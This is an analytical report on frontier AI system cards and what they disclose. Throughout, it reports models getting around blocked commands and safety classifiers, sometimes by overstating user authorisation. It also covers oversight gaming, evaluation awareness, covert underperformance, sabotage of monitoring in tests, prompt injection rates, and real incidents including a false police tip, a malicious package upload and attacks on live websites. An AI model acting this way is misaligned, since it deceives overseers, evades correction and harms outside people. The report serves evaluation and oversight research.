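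In the revision, OpenAI also explained how some tests relate to Astra's training. A model can pass a test that resembles its training without having learned to behave well elsewhere, so tests built afterwards are more informative. OpenAI identified two such tests. In the first, after an automatic reviewer blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the second, when the models met a barrier such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI stated that it had not built training exercises to match the hacking test with a planted target, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

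OpenAI rewrote its section on *metagaming*, its term for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It now uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A monitoring model looks for such cases among runs that had counted as good behaviour. This comes close to measuring what readers most need to know, which is how many of the passes might not carry over to real use. But the monitor has to infer from the chain of thought why the model behaved well. OpenAI presents the rates in charts and says in summary that Astra's are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than Sol's.

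The claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol remained in the card. The evidence supports this claim for the situations OpenAI tested, and the added limits make the claim harder to read as a general guarantee.

### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Anthropic's newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card's alignment tests include an automated behavioural audit, in which one model simulates the user and the setting, the Claude model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. The section headings in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that other tests cover honesty, self-serving bias, escapes from closed test environments, and "goal-guarding", a model's attempts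 to protect its goals from training.

Anthropic measures awareness in the audit differently from Apollo, using a method described in a critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the model's suspicion of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

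Apollo's 50.6% for Astra is higher, but it counts only remarks in the chain of thought, whether or not they affected anything. Anthropic's 43% is arguably more troubling because it counts cases in which suspicion appears to have shaped a choice. Yet, as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit understates how badly Mythos would behave in real use if suspicion made it more cautious, and overstates the problem if suspicion made it careless.

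An outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, reducing the share from 57% to 53%.

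Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, and if so, the 34% underestimates its behaviour in real use. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this prompt change because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. The result is a good reason for Anthropic to run the comparison across its whole audit, but it cannot be used to correct the audit's scores.

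Anthropic also monitors real use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). Anthropic found no long-running strategic deception in this monitoring.

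This figure is lower than the 0.063% for Astra, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI counted tasks, and one task can involve many completions. If a task had 50 completions, each with a 0.01% chance of misconduct, the chance of at least one case would be about 0.5%. The companies' monitors also look for different things.

In the audit, Mythos 5.1's overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than Opus 5's but better than Mythos 5's. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) included a request to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

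### What a deception result needs

Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that readers of any safety result should be able to see its context, such as the comparison, the safeguards and the remaining uncertainty. For deception tests, readers also need to know what the model believed about its situation.

The *Factors* section of the 2019 template could cover part of this. A developer could treat awareness of being tested as a factor and report failures separately for runs with and without it, just as *Gender Shades* reported errors by skin type. Suspicion may be harder to label than the skin type a dermatologist sees in a portrait, because a model may show no visible sign of it. Comparing the two groups of runs can also mislead, because a blatant temptation to deceive may make the model both more suspicious and more deceptive. Developers should therefore also change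 what the model believes, by telling it that it is in a test or by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion, and report how its behaviour changes.

The table lists the fields a deception result needs and what OpenAI disclosed for Apollo's falsification test.

| Field | What the developer should report | Apollo's test in the Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The situation, the temptation and what counts as deception | A brief description |
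| Model tested | Version, safeguards and reasoning setting | Version only |
| Counts | Failures, runs and distinct scenarios, with an upper bound for any zero | Failures and runs |
| Comparison | The same test on an earlier model | Yes |
| Awareness | Share of runs with voiced suspicion and with internal signs of it | Voiced only, for Apollo's samples overall |
| Failures by awareness | Separate rates for runs with and without suspicion | No |
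| Effect of awareness | Change in failures when testers alter the model's belief | No |
| Link to training | Whether the model trained on similar situations | No |
| Ordinary use | The rate of similar behaviour in real or replayed work | Serious flags in a separate simulation |
| Testers | Who ran the test, with what access and for how long | Yes |

Some of the missing entries would be easy to fill. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days, so without running the model again, it could have split many of the existing results by whether Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. With only 17 falsifications, the separate rates would be imprecise, but readers could see whether Astra falsified labels while discussing the possibility of a test.

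## Can a document about a model describe an autonomous agent?

A document about a model can describe an autonomous agent only if the developer tested the model with the tools, permissions and instructions that the agent will have. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act with little supervision, for example by browsing websites, sending email or running code. The harm it can do depends on both the model and this setup, yet most companies that sell agents publish no safety results for the agent itself. Cards can also come out too late, after a developer's own staff have started using the model as an agent.

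### One model with many risk profiles

The smile detector that Mitchell and colleagues documented produced a label, and a person or another program decided what to do with it. An agent acts on its own output. Whoever builds the agent decides which tools it has, which accounts and files it can reach, when it must ask a person, and how much time and computing power it may use. Two agents built on the same model can differ in all of these.

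A user's level of access alone can greatly change what a model will do. With standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that attackers could use a software flaw. It completed 92% for members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted security specialists. OpenAI's monitoring also varies with how people reach the model. In ChatGPT and Codex, a monitoring system can pause Astra when it detects serious misbehaviour. For some requests from outside developers' software, the system can only send an alert, and it does not run on the Chat Completions interface.

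OpenAI's workplace tests show how much instructions matter. The testers put each model into realistic office applications, such as email, project management and sales software. They designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. They ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes.

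| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but lowered Astra's only slightly. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it, so how much safer the newer model is depends on whether the policy is in place. Among the older models, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the policy (19.7%) and slightly better with it (7.2%). OpenAI does not state how many tasks it ran, so this reversal and Astra's small improvement could both be chance.

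The policy is the default for OpenAI's users, so the lower figures are the better guide to OpenAI's own products. A business that builds an agent on the same model with its own instructions may get results closer to the higher figures. The policy helped much more with purchases than with data leaks. An agent can easily identify a purchase and ask the user about it, but it may fail to identify a file as confidential before sharing it.

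### What changes when the agent keeps working

On September 29, OpenAI launched dots, continuously running agents that use Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. Some results in the card's appendix on dots differ from those for Astra in Codex.

In one test, the agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It finds a message board where other agents appear to have posted instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of its runs in Codex and in none of its runs as a dot. It did not follow the instructions in either setup. The dots have a stricter confirmation policy, which restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

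Long sequences of work had the opposite effect. OpenAI gave dots a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. Along the way it changed what the agent was allowed to do, often without telling it, so the agent had to work out the new limits from business records and earlier decisions. The agent committed moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

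A longer sequence gives an agent more chances to go wrong, but that may not fully explain the increase. If each task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 1.3% per task and about 14% over twelve. The observed rate over twelve tasks was higher, so the agent may lose track of its limits as work accumulates, although chance could account for some of the difference.

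More time on a single task made little difference. When OpenAI gave Astra a simulated clock and time budgets from four minutes to a year, the share of runs in which it tried to get around a warning stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%. A developer that tested only long deadlines would therefore have missed the problem with long sequences.

Some risks hardly arise until a model becomes an agent. A dot, for example, reads its user's email, so an attacker could email it instructions. OpenAI ran 100 trials in which a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks written by another model, and none of the attacks succeeded.

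### The AI Agent Index

Many companies sell agents built on models that another company trained. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of what these companies disclose. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were publicly available, worked with little setup, could handle general tasks and could act with limited supervision. Each also had to be popular or come from a prominent or highly valued developer.

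Seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in total, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public material and did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The index describes the agents as of December 31, 2025.

In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that the researchers had found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields. They have since raised the count to 227 on the project's website, the AI Agent Index, without changing the cut-off date. In the revised paper, 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

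Thirteen of the agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy, but developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These four are also the only ones with their own system cards, and all come from companies that train their own models. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with documents about the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent's own safety.

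The index also shows why the model's developer cannot fill the gap alone. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build Breeze agents that run on OpenAI's models. The customer chooses the agent's task and whether it needs approval to act. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. OpenAI could test Astra thoroughly without knowing what task a particular customer's agent performs or whether it needs approval.

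The researchers counted only public information, so a company with an empty field may have done testing that it didn't publish. They also deliberately ignored documents about the underlying model, so an agent built on a well-tested model can have mostly empty safety fields. The figures are almost a year old and exclude agents that companies use only internally.

### Tests of AI research ability

An agent that can do AI research could speed up the development of more capable models, including ones its developers don't yet know how to control. OpenAI calls this risk AI self-improvement and used five tests to assess it in Astra.

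| Test | Task | What the score is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days |
| KernelGen 1P | Write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | A baseline program |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a set quality in less time | A baseline, and the best human solution |
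| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model in five hours | The same model after ordinary instruction training |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science competition problems | A set of strong reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to OpenAI's everyday research. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI calls this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but places it below the indicative threshold for High, reasoning that Astra still solves only some of the hard bugs.

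OpenAI also points out the limits of the NanoGPT test, where the score is the fraction of training time saved. The best human solution saves 72.38%. Astra beat Sol, but OpenAI argues that speeding up a small training run does not show an ability to design and operate a leading model's training run. The distinction is reasonable because the largest runs involve problems that do not arise on a single chip.

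PostTrainBench Lite has a limit that OpenAI does not discuss. Its score is

(S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base),

where the three values are the benchmark scores of the agent's model, the starting model and the instruction-trained version. OpenAI caps the result at 1. If the starting model scores 20 and the instruction-trained one 60, an agent that reaches 50 gets 0.75, but agents that reach 60 and 90 both get 1. The test therefore cannot show how far an agent has surpassed the existing version, which is what someone worried about self-improvement would most want to know.

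Readers cannot check the verdict on debugging, because OpenAI does not state the threshold in the text. With 41 bugs, each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for Astra's score runs from about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 80%, one more solved bug would have put Astra above it. In the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI describes the same result as below the *Critical* threshold, which is higher than High. Both statements can be true, but a result below Critical does not rule out that the model reached High.

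OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines the five results either, and outsiders can't rerun tests that use its private experiments and hardware. The tests also measure the effect on research only indirectly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined High as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI could measure this more directly by comparing how quickly its teams finish projects with and without Astra, but the card's self-improvement section contains no such comparison. Models already contribute to this work. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

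It is also unclear whether Astra did its best. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on an internal software-engineering benchmark and avoid detection. A monitor that read only Astra's chain of thought caught none of the cases, and the first layer of the company's production monitoring caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its skill when told to, but not whether it tends to do so without instructions.

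### Use inside the company before release

Publishing a card at release made sense for a smile detector, which affected few people before then. An agent can delete files, leak data or attack other systems while its developer is still testing it. If it can speed up AI research, it can do so inside the company even if the company never releases it.

OpenAI describes its internal use of Astra in a short section of the card. Its framework requires safeguards even for internal use because of the model's ability to hack and to act alone. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model and restricted access to them. It monitors all use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, and a period of restricted use before it made Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

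OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and testing after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which involved earlier models and very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI described the incident in a separate technical report. It tightened the controls again after determining that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused any work that did not comply. Some work on Astra had apparently begun without the full safeguards.

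The section gives no dates, no number of users and no account of what Astra did during this period. The card's figures on misbehaviour in internal coding are a forecast made by replaying old tasks, and readers can't judge whether it was right without a record of what happened. Anthropic's September card did include a rate from monitoring real internal use.

OpenAI also tested how well its monitoring would catch sabotage. It gave Astra ordinary coding tasks in a reconstruction of the company's systems, along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or copying protected model files. A monitor built for the test, with access to Astra's actions and reasoning, caught nearly every case. The production system was less reliable and sometimes failed to assign the top priority that alerts the security team. Britain's AI Security Institute found no case of Astra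 sabotaging safety research without being told to in a simulated AI company. These tests provide some evidence about both the safeguards and the model's tendencies, but all of them were simulations.

### Anthropic's October report

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which was not part of any release card. It disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

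In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model's card dated from its release in October 2025, about nine months before the incident, so even a perfect account of the model at release could not have included it.

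Other incidents resulted from a faulty test setup. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. A card about the model alone would not mention the network connection that let the models reach real systems.

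Anthropic then changed the environment around its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent tests of unreleased models and found several configuration errors that models had made use of, though none had led to a breach of outside systems.

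### Do later documents solve the timing problem?

The appendix on dots shows that a developer can document a new agent on time. OpenAI published it on launch day, with new tests for risks specific to agents that keep working. But readers must know to look for it near the end of a long card about Astra. It also covers only OpenAI's own product, so a company that builds a similar agent on Astra would have to run its own tests.

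Updates can correct a card, but they can also make results harder to compare. In September, OpenAI revised several alignment tests and reran them. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, tried to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%. OpenAI noted the change and reported both sets of results. Without that note, a reader comparing the new figure with an older card could have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model.

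Incident reports provide evidence of what an agent did in the real world, which tests and simulations cannot. How long after the event they appear depends on how soon the company notices it and, where no law sets a deadline, how soon the company chooses to publish. They are also easy to miss. Someone choosing Haiku 4.5 today would probably read its card and might never find the October report. Anthropic could fix this by putting a dated link to the report in the card, much as OpenAI lists revisions in Astra's change log.

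None of this helps with a model that has no card, such as the research model that attacked other organisations' systems. A report that isn't tied to a release could cover it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* moved towards this by assessing the company's summer 2025 frontier models together, and argued that they posed no significant risk of autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe. A developer could publish such reports on a fixed schedule and include the models it uses only internally. Outsiders would still learn about a new internal model only at the next report, so the interval between reports would have to be short compared with the time the company takes to start using a new model.

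## What do the laboratories' documents contain, and what do they omit?

The leading laboratories now disclose a great deal about their tests for biological weapons, hacking and misaligned behaviour, but very little about their training data or which people their models serve badly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish most of their results in one long card per release, while Google DeepMind divides its results between a short model card and a separate safety report. Reviewers have scored these documents several times and reached different verdicts, mainly because some check whether a topic appears and others check whether an outsider could verify the result.

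### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Both companies have since released newer models, but comparing these cards is fair because the companies wrote them at the same time for competing products. In the table, "no section" means that none of the card's main headings covers the subject.

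| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One sentence, no sources named | Types of source, web crawler and cutoff date |
| Intended use | No section | Link to a policy on prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Results by demographic group | None | No section |
| Stereotype tests | None | BBQ, about three pages |
| Performance by language | No section | Two sets of questions, one to two pages |
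| Biology | High, but not Critical | Could help make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts |
| Cyber | Critical | Anthropic's strongest model so far, with no level given in the summary |
| Deception | OpenAI's own tests and Apollo Research's | Automated audit and honesty tests |
| Autonomy | Below High for AI self-improvement | Low risk from automated AI research |
| Safeguards | Tests of resistance to attack, and monitoring | Tests of what the filters cover and how easily they fail |
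| Outside testers | Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute, SecureBio and Gray Swan | METR and others, though Anthropic ran most tests itself |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals on some tests, and limits of the alignment tests | Error bars on some tests, and a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment |
| Publication and release | Both on September 3 | Dated September 1, with tests from before release |
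| Revision log | Six dated entries | None at the front, though Anthropic's June card has one |

Neither company describes its training data well, but Anthropic gives more detail. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Its GPT-5.6 card, two months earlier, had at least mentioned public, licensed and user-provided material. Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also says that its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and skips pages behind a login. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, at a minimum, a description of how the data are distributed across groups. Neither company provides one, so a reader cannot find out how much of the data was in Hausa or came from Nigeria.

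Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of its models' output varies by language. It reports results on GMMLU, which tests general knowledge in many languages, and MILU, which covers Indian languages. This section is the closest in either card to the breakdown by group that the 2019 template required, but it covers only some of the ways users differ. A model could do well on written questions in Hindi and still misunderstand the English that many people in Delhi write.

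Anthropic still runs BBQ, the test for stereotyped answers. BBQ takes up about three of the card's roughly 210 pages, while the section on the model's own welfare, including its preferences and signs of distress, takes up 27. Page counts are only a rough guide to a company's priorities, because a new kind of assessment needs much more explanation than a familiar benchmark.

On hacking, the companies ran similar tests but stated their conclusions differently. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, the top level in its framework, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its strongest model for cybersecurity but assigns no level, although it does assign one for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports there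 that the model matches or beats its predecessor, but not whether it crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they treat tests that may be saturated, meaning too easy for the model. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. OpenAI suspected that two of its biology tests were becoming saturated, but still counted them when it decided, as a precaution, to treat Astra as High. Anthropic's concern about simulated targets is reasonable, since they may be easier to persuade than real people, but readers get a worrying score without a verdict and so learn little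 about the risk.

Readers could in principle compare the companies' models directly on the tests both use, such as ExploitBench for hacking and HealthBench for medical advice, but a small difference in scores could come from the tests rather than the models. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable because its datasets and graders change. Anthropic takes most of its competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards, where the test conditions may have been different.

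### OpenAI

OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 covers severe risks near the front. It describes the models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, then the safeguards. The safeguards part includes threat modelling, which the 2019 template had no section for. Mowshowitz lists a separate threat-modelling section for AI self-improvement.

The risk levels have also changed. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement. About eleven weeks later, it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

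Some of the newer biology tests are hard for outsiders to repeat. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training, which makes a high score more convincing. But outsiders can't rerun the test without the same private data, so readers must trust OpenAI's account of it.

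Even a clear percentage can mislead a customer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. In the September card, OpenAI reports that robustness to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over individual queries. But an attacker can try many times. If a model resists each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it resists all n of them is

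rⁿ.

A model's chance of withstanding 100 prompt injection attempts in a row is about 2% at the older rate and 81% at the newer one. This improvement is much bigger than a rise of 3.56 percentage points suggests, but the attacker would still have about a one in five chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI already passes a model only if it withstands every attempt. The same measure would be useful for prompt injection.

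OpenAI spreads its results over a growing set of documents. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on October 26, 2026, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, under many of the same headings as the Astra card. The most important omission for Astra is any measure of whether it works less well for some groups of users.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's September card begins with training data and outside testing, then covers severe risks, cybersecurity, ordinary safeguards, agents, alignment, model welfare and capabilities. The alignment section is the longest, at 49 pages, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The card is about a third shorter than the 319-page June card for Fable 5.

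Anthropic includes several unfavourable findings in its opening summary for Mythos 5.1. It reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also reports weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, because it was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. OpenAI discloses in its Astra summary that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

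The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 9, has the same broad structure. Mowshowitz found no meaningful changes in the section on training. He agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold for biological weapons, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what results would have changed its conclusion.

One of the biology exercises illustrates the objection. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 people in the first group and 14 of the 16 in the second judged that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, nearly double the 8.4 days estimated for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader cannot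 tell which of these measures would have decided the matter, or at what level.

Automated AI research raises a similar problem. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for this risk. The estimate alone does not prove him right, because a model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. But if the threshold were stated as a measured speed-up, readers could compare the estimate with it. The most important omission in Anthropic's recent cards is a clear account of what evidence would reverse its decisions.

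Anthropic has also used a card to disclose a safeguard that users could not see operating. In the first version of the Fable 5 card, it explained that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* the day after the card was published. On June 11, Anthropic noted in the card's changelog that an earlier version had described the safeguard's initial form.

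This affects outside tests as well as users. Suppose a researcher measures Fable 5's skill at AI research through the public product and gets a low score. The model may lack the skill, or the safeguard may be holding it back. The researcher would learn about the safeguard only by reading the relevant passage in a very long card, and even then could not tell which explanation was right without access to a version without it.

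### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has kept the name "model card" and some of its original purpose. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promised more information than earlier cards about the training dataset, distribution and intended uses, to help developers build more responsible products. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) describes the format as a source of essential information that the company may update, for example when it revises a model.

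Google DeepMind covers severe risks in a separate document, its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. There it explains how it looked for situations in which the model could plausibly help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It also estimated how much harm each situation might cause, and used the estimates to decide which situations to prioritise. It calls the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

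Google's second report comes close to what Mitchell and colleagues asked for in their prompt about the likelihood and magnitude of harms, though Google put this material outside the model card. Dividing the material lets a developer who wants to know what Gemini is for read a short document, and lets a biosecurity specialist go straight to the detail. But the card's most important omission is the evidence behind its summary of severe risks. Someone who doesn't know about the second report could easily conclude that Google had done much less testing than it had.

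Google has also published late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had signed the Seoul commitments on disclosure. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Until then, users had to decide whether to rely on the model without seeing the test results. When the card appeared, Fortune reported that a governance expert criticised it as meagre.

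### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar complaints in 2025. Fortune described it as about as long and detailed as Google's, and its most important omission was how Meta tested for severe dangers. For its newer Muse Spark model, Meta published a *Safety & Preparedness Report*. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares documents from four laboratories, including this report. Samadi asks whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has to accept the company's judgement, however detailed the rest of the document is.

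xAI builds its documents around severe harm. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company names malicious use and loss of control as its two main categories of risk. A model that understands some users less well than others fits neither category, so this structure leaves the original concern of model cards without an obvious place. The card for Grok 4.1, as *AI Transparency Atlas* describes it, concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and abilities that could be used for good or harm, though it also covers data and training.

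Several Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns laboratories' documents into trading cards, includes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from the summer of 2026. It includes nothing from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, but it covers only 28 models, 16 of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. For DeepSeek's older R1, the most important omission was testing for biological or chemical dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "None" for those tests.

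Which omissions matter most depends on whether a model's weights are public. Outsiders can test a downloadable model on different dialects or groups themselves, so a missing demographic result is easier to make up for. A missing test for dangerous abilities is more serious, because the developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further, so a card that reports only how often the original model refuses harmful requests gives little information about the risk.

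### What the reviewers count

*AI Transparency Atlas* rated each topic in its 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65% of the cards, and bias and fairness in about 60%, well below the technical topics. According to a caption in the paper, safety-critical topics often fell below 50%, but the only figure that low in the text is for interpretability. The caption better describes detailed coverage, since many cards mentioned safety or bias only superficially. With 100 cards, the margin of error on a figure of 60% is about ten percentage points.

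The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. This makes it harder to search for a topic, and readers may think a card omits information that appears under an unusual heading.

In a second exercise, the researchers scored 50 models. A program searched the public web for each topic, and three language models rated what it found by majority vote. The exercise cost less than $3. A company could get credit for information in a blog post or separate report, so the scores measure how much it has published anywhere, not how complete its card is.

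The score is out of 100. Tests for severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks can earn up to 10 points, and tests for deception up to 4. Tests for fairness and bias can earn up to 3, with no separate points for results by demographic group. Deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety are each worth 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. Companies lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety.

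The paper puts xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic at about 80% compliance. But the 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, tied with the image-generation company Midjourney for the lowest score. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The two projects disagree mainly because they measure different things. Stanford's researchers ask about things companies rarely disclose, such as training data, computing power and how people use a model after release. *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI concentrates on. Its automated method may also have been generous, since three language models can all rate a passage as detailed without checking whether the detail is useful. The Stanford score is more useful to a customer who wants to know where a model's data came from.

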